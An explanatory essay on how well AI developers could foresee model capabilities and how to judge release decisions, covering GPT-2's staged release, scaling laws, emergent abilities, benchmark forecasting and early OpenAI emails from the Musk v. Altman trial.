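# How far AI developers could foresee capability progress, and how to judge past release decisions

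## What does it mean to foresee an AI capability, and what did developers have to decide?

AI companies decide who may use each new model before anyone knows what people will do with it. They can keep the model inside the company, share it with a few partners, sell access over the internet, or publish it for anyone to copy. Any of these decisions rests on a forecast, stated or not, of what the model can do and what would happen if other people had it.

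The early case people return to is GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI, then a little-known research laboratory, announced on 14 February 2019 but declined to publish. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited "concerns about malicious applications", among them fake news articles and spam, and OpenAI released a much smaller version instead. GPT-2 would now look trivial, and matching it has become far cheaper. In a note that Willison (2026) reposted, the researcher Andrej Karpathy put its original training cost at about $43,000 and reported beating its test scores with three hours of computing, for about $73.

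People still argue about whether OpenAI was right to withhold the full GPT-2 model. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported a day after the announcement that most academic language researchers opposed the decision because they thought the model was nothing special and suspected a bid for publicity. An essay in The Gradient, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, defended it. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, thought in *Import AI 375* (2024) that OpenAI had identified real misuses but expected them too soon. The argument resumed in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic declined to offer its Claude Mythos Preview model to the public. The critic Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, called this the same routine of "scare, hype, release", run by some of the same people. The Decoder, in *From GPT-2 to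 Claude Mythos*, distinguished the two cases because Anthropic could point to real software flaws that its model had found.

The dispute is partly about motives. But "OpenAI foresaw the danger" can also mean several things, and it may be true in one sense and false in another. Distinguishing these senses requires a few technical concepts.

### Language models and how developers measure them

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. To write, the program picks one of the likelier words, adds it to the text, and repeats. (Most models work with fragments of words, which engineers call tokens, but the principle is the same.)

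The calculation that turns text into probabilities uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. During training, the developer's computers go through a large amount of text, compare the model's probabilities with the word that came next, and adjust each parameter slightly to make that word more probable. The final values are called the weights. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on text from 8 million web pages. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has it can run the model without the developer's help or permission and can train it further to change how it behaves.

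GPT-2 could translate and summarise a little, although nobody programmed it to do either. OpenAI's explanation was that ordinary web text contains many incidental examples of such tasks, so a program trained only to predict the next word learns them too. Foresight is a problem because developers do not directly choose what a language model will be able to do. They choose the text, the size and the length of training, and find out the model's capabilities afterwards.

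Training compute is the total number of calculations that go into training. Developers often express it in chips and hours. By Karpathy's account, GPT-2 took 32 of Google's specialised TPU chips for 168 hours, at $8 per chip per hour:

32 × 168 × $8 ≈ $43,000

The basic measure of how well training has gone is the loss, the model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. If the model gave probability *p* to the word that actually came next, its loss on that word is −ln *p*. A word that the model thought certain costs nothing, a word to which it gave an even chance costs 0.69, and a word to which it gave one chance in a hundred costs 4.6. Averaged over a text of *N* words, the loss is

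*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

where *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually occurred, from the first to the last. Researchers often report *e* to the power *L* instead, under the name perplexity. It has a handy reading: a perplexity of 18 means that the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 18 equally likely words. On WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text, GPT-2 reached a perplexity of 18.3 where the previous record was 39.1. In terms of loss, that is a fall from 3.67 to 2.91.

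People outside a laboratory mostly care about what a model can do, rather than its loss. Developers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. One of the benchmarks OpenAI reported for GPT-2 was the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a program can tell what a pronoun in an ambiguous sentence refers to. GPT-2 scored 70.7 per cent, compared with 63.7 for the best earlier system and more than 92 for people. It was far behind specialised programs at question answering, summarising and translation.

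### The choice of who gets the model

Release is often discussed as a choice between open and closed, but there are several positions in between. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged them in six levels, from a system that nobody outside the developer can touch to one whose every component is public. The options that matter most for the decisions since 2019 are these:

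| Option | What outsiders can do | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing, beyond reading what the developer chooses to publish | Yes, by widening access at any time |
| Selected partners | Named organisations use the model on agreed terms | Largely, if the weights stay with the developer |
| Hosted access | Customers send requests to the developer's computers, through a web page or from their own programs | Yes, by blocking users, adding filters or switching the model off |
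| Staged release | Smaller versions come first, or fewer users, and access widens after review | The developer can halt before the next stage, but cannot recall weights already published |
| Open weights | Anyone can run, study and alter the model, and strip out its safeguards | No |
| Fully open | As with open weights, plus the training data and code | No |

Solaiman sees risks in both fully open and fully closed release. Releasing a model more openly makes it easier for outsiders to audit it and do research on it, but harder for anyone to control how people use it. A more closed release leaves more power with the few companies that can afford to build such systems.

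A developer can suspend and later restore access to a model it hosts, but it can't do this with weights that people have already downloaded. On 12 June 2026, the US government put export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot, so it suspended both models for everyone, then restored access on 1 July after the government lifted the controls.

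Still, the middle options do not always keep a model under its developer's control. Stability AI, a British company, began a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 by hosting the model, and someone leaked the weights 12 days later. Partners can share passwords or pass files to colleagues, and Solaiman regards restrictions on who may download a model as an unreliable barrier, though still a barrier. A rival can also ask a hosted model many questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. The developer may later cut off the rival's access, but the rival keeps the answers.

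Withholding a model has limited effect because other people keep working. OpenAI acknowledged in 2019 that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2 and publish the result. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications of such systems. A developer can later release a model it withheld, but users will still have lost the use of it in the meantime.

A developer can also make different release decisions for different users of the same model. In June 2026 Anthropic offered one underlying model in two forms. It released Fable 5 to the general public with filters that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. It offered Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity filters lifted, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

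OpenAI said in a May 2019 update that staged release was meant to give people time to assess the models, discuss their implications and evaluate the impact after each stage. This works to the extent that a small version gives a fair idea of what a larger one will do. In the Anthropic paper *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues warned that some harmful behaviour could appear only in the larger model.

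### Five objects of foresight

Ganguli and colleagues found that the next model's loss was the most predictable thing about it. When a developer increases model size, the amount of training text and compute together, the loss falls along a smooth curve, which is a straight line if both axes are logarithmic. A developer can train some small models, fit a formula called a scaling law to their losses, and use it to estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it.

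Benchmark scores follow loss less closely. As loss falls, scores tend to rise on average across many tasks, but the score on a single benchmark can stay flat for a long time and then rise. Google's DeepMind laboratory tested different sizes of its Gopher model on a broad test of knowledge and language understanding, where random guessing would score 25 per cent. Every version below 6 billion parameters scored under 30 per cent, while the version with 280 billion parameters scored 60 per cent.

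A particular ability is even harder to predict. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of three-digit addition in GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters answered correctly less than 1 per cent of the time, the version with 13 billion did so 8 per cent of the time, and the version with 175 billion did so 80 per cent of the time. Someone could have predicted the largest model's loss very accurately and still been entirely wrong about whether it could add. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to forecasting the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than the weather on a given day. Any one skill accounts for a tiny part of the text that a model predicts, so it can change a great deal while the average over all text barely changes.

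Foreseeing AI capabilities also includes knowing what an already trained model can do. People can type anything into a language model, and its developer may not learn of an ability until somebody happens to ask for it. The makers of *AI Dungeon*, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found that players could steer it into discussing any subject, and so had access to the general model.

Forecasting when a capability will arrive is a further problem. A scaling law predicts the loss from a given amount of compute and text, but not when a company will raise the money or how fast chips and training methods will improve. Developers also have two dates to forecast, when some laboratory first has the capability and when almost anybody can afford it. Karpathy's figures for GPT-2 imply a 600-fold fall in cost over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. A developer who expects a fall like that will judge differently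 how long withholding a model can delay wider access to its capabilities.

The last thing to foresee is the model's effects once people use it, which also depend on who wants to do harm, how much skill it takes, and what else is available to them. Clark thought OpenAI had misjudged these effects by asking what an "evil OpenAI" would do with GPT-2. Very few organisations had OpenAI's skills and resources, and large-scale misuse could not happen until there were products simple enough for everyone else to use, such as ChatGPT.

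Judging by Clark's own assessment of the GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI was right about the direction of progress and several kinds of misuse, but wrong about when the misuse would happen and how much damage it would do. OpenAI predicted in 2019 that performance would keep improving with more compute and data, and it did. It also listed misleading news, impersonation, abusive or faked posts, and spam and phishing as possible misuses. By 2024, on Clark's account, all of these had happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and they had done less damage than OpenAI had feared. OpenAI did not list the use Clark judged probably the most disruptive, which was producing low-grade text to make money online.

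That is one author's assessment of a forecast that Clark had helped to write, and it is necessarily rough because the original post gave no dates or probabilities. OpenAI had written only that it could "imagine" these uses. A forecast in that form is hard to prove wrong, and people can find support for calling it either prescient or alarmist.

Loss is the easiest of the five to calculate but the least useful for judging whether a release is wise. The effects matter most and are the hardest to predict. How serious this difficulty is depends on the option chosen. With hosted access, a developer can watch what users do and correct a bad guess, whereas publishing weights requires the guess to be good enough at the time of release. Withholding a model also depends on a forecast that harm would otherwise come soon and that the delay will help someone prepare for it.

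### The decisions in order of date

- **14 February 2019:** OpenAI announces GPT-2, publishes a version with 117 million parameters and withholds the full model.
- **May 2019:** OpenAI publishes a version with 345 million parameters and shares the two larger ones with partners in AI and security.
- **November 2019:** OpenAI publishes the weights of the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters.
- **June 2020:** OpenAI offers hosted access to GPT-3 and keeps the weights.
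- **2023:** Meta publishes the weights of its Llama language models.
- **February 2026:** Anthropic first has models of the Mythos class, according to its chief executive Dario Amodei, as Constantin reported in *I take responsibility* (2026), and does not offer them to the public.
- **7 April 2026:** Anthropic announces, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), that Claude Mythos Preview will go only to partners working on cyber defence.
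- **June 2026:** Anthropic puts a Mythos-class model, Claude Fable 5, on general sale with new safeguards.

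## What could developers calculate about a model before training it?

A large training run costs too much for a developer to try it several ways and keep the best result. Developers use scaling laws, fitted to the losses of small models, to plan the one large run they can afford and to estimate, before training, how well the model will predict text. Researchers still disagree about how far developers can infer the model's abilities from that estimate.

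### From small models to a formula

The basic regularity was in print more than a year before OpenAI announced GPT-2. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, studied translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu. They cut each set of training examples into portions, each roughly twice the size of the one before. For each portion they searched for the model that fitted best and measured its error on examples they had kept aside. The error followed a power law:

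error = *a* × *m*⁻ᵇ

where *m* is the number of training examples, and *a* and *b* are constants that differ from task to task. Under a power law, doubling the examples always multiplies the error by the same factor, however many there were to begin with. Taking logarithms gives ln(error) = ln *a* − *b* ln *m*, which is the equation of a straight line, so a researcher can extend it from the small runs to a larger one.

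Theory suggested that *b* should be 0.5 or 1. Hestness and colleagues mostly measured values between 0.07 and 0.35, so developers have to find the slope by experiment. Better model designs lowered the line without making it steeper. The line flattens at both ends because a model with very little data does hardly better than guessing, and one with a lot of data approaches an error that more data cannot remove.

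Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did the same for language models at OpenAI. Their paper came out in January 2020, two months after the company released the full GPT-2. They trained models with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters, in the amount of text and in training compute, as long as none of the three ran short. For a developer who divides a compute budget well, their formula is

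*L* = (3.1 × 10⁸ ÷ *C*)⁰·⁰⁵

where *C* is training compute in petaflop/s-days, a unit of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ calculations. It gives these values:

| Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 6.6 |

Ten to the power −0.05 is 0.891, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, wherever the developer starts. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times. (These losses are per token on OpenAI's own collection of web text, so they are not comparable with GPT-2's score on WikiText-2.)

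Training large models is expensive, but Ganguli and colleagues argue that scaling laws reduce the risk of the investment because a developer can compare the cost of a run with its calculated result in advance. Kaplan and colleagues also found that many design choices hardly affected the loss. Varying a model's proportions 40-fold while holding its size fixed changed the loss by only a few per cent.

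Kaplan and colleagues' largest model was about the size of GPT-2. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters, so applying the formula to it was a long extrapolation. They saw no bend at the upper end of their data, though they noted that the line must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

### A good fit that gave bad advice

Kaplan and colleagues used their equations to recommend how to split a compute budget between model size and training text, and their recommendation turned out to be wrong. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens of training text. (The 6 is there because, for each token, each parameter takes part in about two calculations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when training adjusts it.) With a fixed budget, a developer who trains a larger model must therefore use less text.

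Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any additional compute to make the model larger. By their exponents, a developer with 100 times as much compute should train a model about 29 times as large on only about 3.5 times as much text. Other developers took much the same approach. DeepMind's Gopher was larger than GPT-3, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and concluded that size and text should grow in equal proportion. A hundredfold budget should then buy a model ten times as large and ten times as much text. They reached this answer in three ways, one of which was to fit the formula

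*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

Here *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain what word comes next. The term with *N* is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the term with *D* is the extra loss from training it on limited text. Enlarging the model shrinks only the *N* term, so a developer who keeps adding parameters without adding text eventually reduces the loss very little.

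Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by spending Gopher's budget differently. Their model, Chinchilla, had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text:

Gopher: 6 × 280 billion × 300 billion ≈ 5.0 × 10²³ calculations

Chinchilla: 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ calculations

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks, and scored 67.5 per cent on the broad knowledge test, compared with Gopher's 60 per cent.

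The mistake in the earlier work came largely from how Kaplan and colleagues measured short training runs. During training, a developer gradually makes smaller adjustments to the model's weights, and the final loss is lowest when this schedule ends at about the same time as the training text. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every model, so the losses they recorded partway through a run were higher than those of a run planned to be that short. Most of their models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and puts GPT-3 and Gopher at only one or two.

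A formula can fit its data well and still predict poorly how good a model a given amount of compute can produce. The 2020 formula described models trained in one particular way, and someone then found a better way. A developer who used the formula to estimate how much compute a rival would need to match its model would have overestimated.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The best-known advance prediction for a commercial model appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted the formula *L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c*, where *c* is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run started, OpenAI used the formula, without any partial results from the run, to predict the model's final loss on a collection of its own code that was not in the training data. The actual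 loss was very close to the prediction.

OpenAI also predicted part of a score that is meaningful to users, GPT-4's result on HumanEval, which tests whether a model can write short Python functions. Using models with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI fitted a power law to the average of −ln(pass rate), where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that work. It sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training finished. The prediction for the third-easiest group, shown in the published graph, was very accurate. OpenAI reported that its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

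The forecast left out the 15 hardest problems. The method needs each small model's pass rate on each problem, so every small model has to solve every problem at least once. It therefore cannot forecast performance on tasks that the small models never complete, which are the tasks a developer would most like to know about before a release. OpenAI also reported no advance prediction for the simulated bar exam, where GPT-4 scored in the top tenth of candidates and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored in the bottom tenth.

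OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. Its example was "hindsight neglect", a task from a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Each question describes a bet, including the odds and the outcome, and asks whether taking it was a good decision. The right answer depends only on the odds, but the models tended to answer based on the outcome. Earlier models had done worse on this task as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier results would have wrongly expected GPT-4 to do even worse.

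Outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's calculation because the company withheld the model's size, training compute and data. They can check a later test by Marin, a project that publishes its models and methods. Marin reports that it registered a forecast of the final loss for the largest model in its Delphi series, which has 25 billion parameters. It says the forecast came within 0.2 per cent of the actual loss and used 300 times less compute than the training run.

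The accuracy of a loss forecast depends a good deal on how careful the method is. *Meta Models* (2026) compared ways of forecasting the losses of Delphi's seven largest runs. The Delphi team's own forecasts were off by 0.018 on average, while a standard Chinchilla formula fitted to the smaller runs was off by 0.149. In perplexity, these are errors of about 2 per cent and 16 per cent.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

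The jump in GPT-3's three-digit addition is one of several such cases. Ganguli and colleagues also describe Google models that wrote small programs. The share of programs that solved the problem hardly changed while the models grew a hundredfold, then rose from 6 to 13 per cent when the model doubled in size. Ganguli and colleagues could not say when or why such jumps happen.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of examples. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. On a graph, the score stays near what guessing would give until some amount of training compute and then climbs well above it. Their list includes these:

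| Ability | Model family and size | Training compute (calculations) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers, after extra training to write out the working | LaMDA, 40 million parameters | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Doing better at mathematical word problems by reasoning in steps | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
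| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

In the two rows about adding longer numbers, a tiny model started to benefit from written-out working on eight-digit sums with about 1/3,500 of the training compute that GPT-3 needed to handle four- and five-digit sums. The point at which an ability appears therefore depends heavily on how people train and question the model, and Wei and colleagues warn against treating it as a fixed property of the ability. This matters for release decisions because users can invent new techniques after a model is public, so a developer's tests at release may miss what the same weights can do a year later.

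The last row shows that developers can misread their own model's poor score. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on that test when given a single example. OpenAI's researchers suggested that the cause might be that GPT-3 reads text in only one direction, and proposed trying a model that reads in both. Google's much larger PaLM later passed the test without that change.

### Do the jumps come from the scoring?

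Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that researchers had produced most of these jumps themselves by the way they marked the answers. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get all of them right. If its chance of getting any one step right is *p*, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing the task is *p*¹⁰:

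| Success on each step | Success on the ten-step task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a task has many steps and a model must get every one right, a model that improves steadily from 50 to 80 per cent success per step will still fail the task almost every time. Improving from 80 to 99 per cent takes it from usually failing to usually succeeding. On a graph of completed tasks this looks like a new ability, although nothing abrupt has happened inside the model.

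Small tests make the effect look sharper. On a test of 100 ten-step tasks, a model with a 0.1 per cent chance of completing each task will score zero about nine times in ten, and researchers may conclude that it lacks the ability altogether.

To test their explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues counted the wrong digits in GPT-3's answers to multiplication and addition problems, instead of marking each answer right or wrong. The sudden improvement became gradual. When they kept the strict marking but used many more test questions, even the smaller models did better than chance. Wei's team had taken many of their examples from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities there appeared under two ways of marking, exact match and multiple choice, which give no credit for a near miss. They also produced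 artificial jumps in the scores of image-processing models by choosing a strict measure.

This is good evidence that many published jumps came from the scoring, but it does not cover every case. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in small models even with continuous measures, and notes that Schaeffer and colleagues had acknowledged that some real discontinuities might exist. Quanta Magazine also reported that other scientists did not think Schaeffer and colleagues' work had fully disproved the idea of emergence.

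Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. On six tasks, they found that loss on the correct answers improved steadily in small models whose scores were still close to chance. But they pointed out that this improvement did not let them predict the model size at which scores would start to rise.

### When does a harmful use become practical?

Developers deciding on a release still have reason to worry that larger models may acquire unpredictable new abilities, although Schaeffer suggested to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that people could perhaps stop worrying about this.

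Breaking into a computer usually requires every step in a series to succeed, so an attacker who completes nine steps out of ten may still not get in. All-or-nothing scoring is therefore often the right measure of practical harm, even though it hides gradual progress from researchers. If a model's success rate on a ten-step attack rises from 11 to 90 per cent, the people it threatens are in much greater danger, even if the model improved gradually on the individual steps.

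Developers can still get a warning from the smooth curve. A developer that measures 80 per cent success per step, and sees the figure rising with each model, can work out that a large change in completed attacks is close. But small errors in the per-step forecast become large errors in the forecast for the whole task. If a developer predicts 95 per cent per step and could be wrong by two points either way, success on the ten-step task could be anything from 48 to 74 per cent. With 50 steps the range is from 3 to 22 per cent, and a developer might reasonably treat those two results differently.

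The formula also assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently of the others. Schaeffer and colleagues say this is untrue and use the assumption only as an approximation. A model that notices and fixes its mistakes will succeed more often than the formula predicts.

Being able to retry can make an attack practical even when the model's benchmark score is low. If an attack works 11 per cent of the time and the attacker can tell when it has worked, 20 independent attempts give about a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. A target that locks everyone out after one failure removes most of this advantage.

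A developer can therefore use the smooth curve if it has already thought of the harmful task, divided it into steps, measured the model on each, and estimated how many attempts a user will get. The curve doesn't help with uses nobody has thought to test. The work of Schaeffer and colleagues weakens the claim that sudden abilities are unpredictable in principle, but such abilities may still surprise a developer in practice.

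### Predicting benchmark scores

Even scores on ordinary multiple-choice tests are difficult to forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) investigated why, using twelve benchmarks and five families of models. In their main example, a science test, the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, out of everything it could write, rose closely in line with training compute for about 90 per cent of the questions. The figure fell to about 40 per cent when they compared the correct answer only with the other options on offer, as such tests do, and fell further when they marked each answer simply right or wrong.

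Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 2 per cent and the most tempting wrong option 3 per cent. A larger model might give them 4 and 5 per cent. It has doubled its probability for the right answer and still gets the question wrong. A developer therefore has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change too, and can't get that from the loss. Switching to a smoother measure of multiple-choice answers did not restore predictability, which partly revises the 2023 argument.

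*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39 per cent) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, scores jumped, got worse, rose and fell, varied too much to interpret, or showed no trend. Results also depended on the experimental set-up. On a test of common-sense questions, the scores of one team's models rose and fell while those of another's followed a clean line, though the two teams had used several of the same training datasets. The 39 per cent figure comes from one study's models and one type of formula, so it is not a general success rate. Still, the findings show that a developer needs to check whether a benchmark is predictable before relying on a forecast of it.

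Other recent results are more encouraging. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted accuracy directly to training compute and found that several popular benchmarks scaled predictably. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) calls the overall record mixed but cites a finding that helps explain the differences: models with the same loss have much the same abilities if they were trained on the same data, even when they differ in size and design. A developer that uses the same data for its small runs and its large one therefore has a better chance of predicting the large model's abilities than an outsider comparing models from several companies.

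Outsiders can rarely train a series of models, so some use a method called an observational scaling law. They collect the published scores of many existing models and look for a few underlying abilities that account for most of the differences, much as psychologists infer general ability from separate tests. Then they estimate how these abilities grow with compute and how each benchmark depends on them. Ruan and colleagues took this approach in 2024. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) extends it by allowing for differences between model families. The method takes little compute, but it can only describe relationships among existing models, and those relationships may change with a new way of training.

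*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a small neural network, instead of fitting a single formula, to predict how accuracy would develop on 66 tasks. The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. It requires the scores a model has achieved so far, so it is more useful for deciding whether to continue a training run than whether to begin one.

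None of this helps with the 15 problems that OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 forecast. Small models score zero or close to it on them, so there is no trend to extend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by giving the models hints. The researchers showed a model part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden, or let a stronger model influence its choice of words. With enough help, even small models got some answers right, and their accuracy rose smoothly as the hints grew. The researchers fitted one S-shaped curve relating accuracy to both compute and hints, then set the hints to zero to predict how a large model would do unaided.

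They tried this with the Delphi models on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. The largest model scored 25.9 per cent. A forecast with hints, made from models with at most a thousandth of its compute, came within 3 percentage points, while a standard curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Standard curves can also overestimate scores. On a mathematics competition, a curve fitted to two small models predicted close to 100 per cent for a larger model that scored 12, while the forecast with hints missed by 3 points. Across all the tests, hints reduced the typical error from 21 points to 4.3.

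That is a large improvement on the cases that matter most for foresight, but the method needs a correct worked solution to each problem, so somebody must already be able to do the task. Chance differences between training runs also affected the results. With a single run at each of the original sizes, the average error on the Delphi models was 10.2 points, compared with 3.3 when the researchers averaged repeated runs. They tested the method only on questions with a single answer, and suggest trying it on longer tasks and safety tests.

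### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

The formulas for loss describe training on text. Developers now follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes the successful answers more likely. Its result is a success rate, which cannot go above 100 per cent, so a power law is a poor fit. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses an S-shaped curve instead:

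*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) ÷ (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)ᴮ)

*R*₀ is the success rate at the start, *A* is the ceiling, *C*ₘ is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. The researchers fitted the curve to the early part of a run lasting 100,000 hours of chip time, and the rest of the run followed it closely.

They also found that different methods have different ceilings, and that a method that does better at small scale can do worse at large scale. Suppose two methods both start at 20 per cent, with *B* equal to 1. Method X has a ceiling of 50 per cent and gets halfway from its starting score to that ceiling after 2,000 hours. Method Y has a ceiling of 70 per cent but takes 20,000 hours to get halfway. After 2,000 hours, X scores 35 per cent and Y about 25. After 200,000 hours, X scores about 50 per cent and Y about 65. A developer who tested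 both only briefly would choose X and underestimate what reinforcement learning could achieve.

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) used models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters to estimate how efficiently one with 72 billion would learn mathematics. Larger models learned more efficiently, but the advantage levelled off. These studies measure success on problems like those used in training, so a developer who can predict how well a model will do on more mathematics problems still does not know how the same training will affect its ability to find software flaws.

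A model's abilities also depend on how much computation it uses when answering. It uses more when it reasons in steps, a method included in Wei's table because it only began to help above about 10²³ calculations of training compute. Users can also let a model make many attempts and keep the best. A forecast based on training compute alone leaves out this additional computation, which the user controls.

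van Adrichem and colleagues found that the number of attempts can even change which model looks stronger. They took seven models that scored between 1.7 and 3.0 per cent on part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, and compared two rankings. One used the average score per attempt and the other used the share of questions a model answered correctly at least once. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the two rankings agreed at 0.62 with five attempts per question and at only 0.05 with fifty. On competition mathematics, by contrast, the order of another seven models stayed the same up to fifty attempts.

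Developers could measure this directly by running many attempts, but that is expensive on long tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on simulated attacks against computer networks, allowing up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt by a leading model costs about $3,000 to $5,000. If a model succeeded once in a hundred attempts, seeing one success would cost $300,000 to $500,000 on average.

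## What did people inside the laboratories expect before ChatGPT?

Before OpenAI had scaling laws to plan with, its leaders relied mostly on judgement. Much of what they wrote to each other is now public because Elon Musk, a co-founder and the largest early donor, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The case went to trial in California in spring 2026. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists the exhibits, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* gathers many of the emails.

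The date of each statement matters because a witness in 2026 knew that ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had been an enormous success, which someone writing an email in 2017 could not have known. Even the old emails came out through people with a case to argue. GeekWire described one batch of exhibits as a partial record selected to support Musk's claims, and OpenAI published its own selection of emails to rebut them.

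### From missing ideas to bigger computers

In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and later its chief scientist, told Musk that nobody could yet build AI because key ideas were missing. He said that large clusters of computers were worth having but mattered less than ideas, and that he could not tell whether existing computers were fast enough.

Seventeen months later, in a July 2017 email that OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, Sutskever put far more weight on hardware. He argued that neural networks, the kind of program behind recent progress, were an old idea that had only needed faster computers. Breakthroughs had come from models that took seven to ten days to train, he wrote, because researchers lose track of slower experiments, so hardware speed limited what they could discover. Several ideas were still missing, such as how a system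 could use its knowledge of one thing to learn another, but he expected people to find them once they could run big enough experiments in seven to ten days.

The goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's leaders and advisers made several estimates of what it would take:

| Date | Who | Expectation | Record |
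|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Sutskever | Ideas matter more than large clusters | Email written then |
| Early 2017 | OpenAI's leaders | AGI will take billions of dollars a year | Recalled in 2024 |
| July 2017 | Sutskever | The hardware for AGI could cost less than $10 billion in all | Email written then |
| November 2017 | Greg Brockman, co-founder | OpenAI needs at most $150 million for 2018 | Journal written then |
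| January 2018 | Andrej Karpathy, by then at Tesla | Compute is probably necessary for AGI and possibly sufficient | Email written then |
| December 2018 | Musk | OpenAI needs billions a year immediately | Email written then |

OpenAI's leaders were less certain than the recollection in the second row suggests. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that its leaders had realised early in 2017 how much capital they would need. They did discuss $10 billion that year, but OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces a journal entry in which Brockman thought that, for the moment, more money would not speed up the work.

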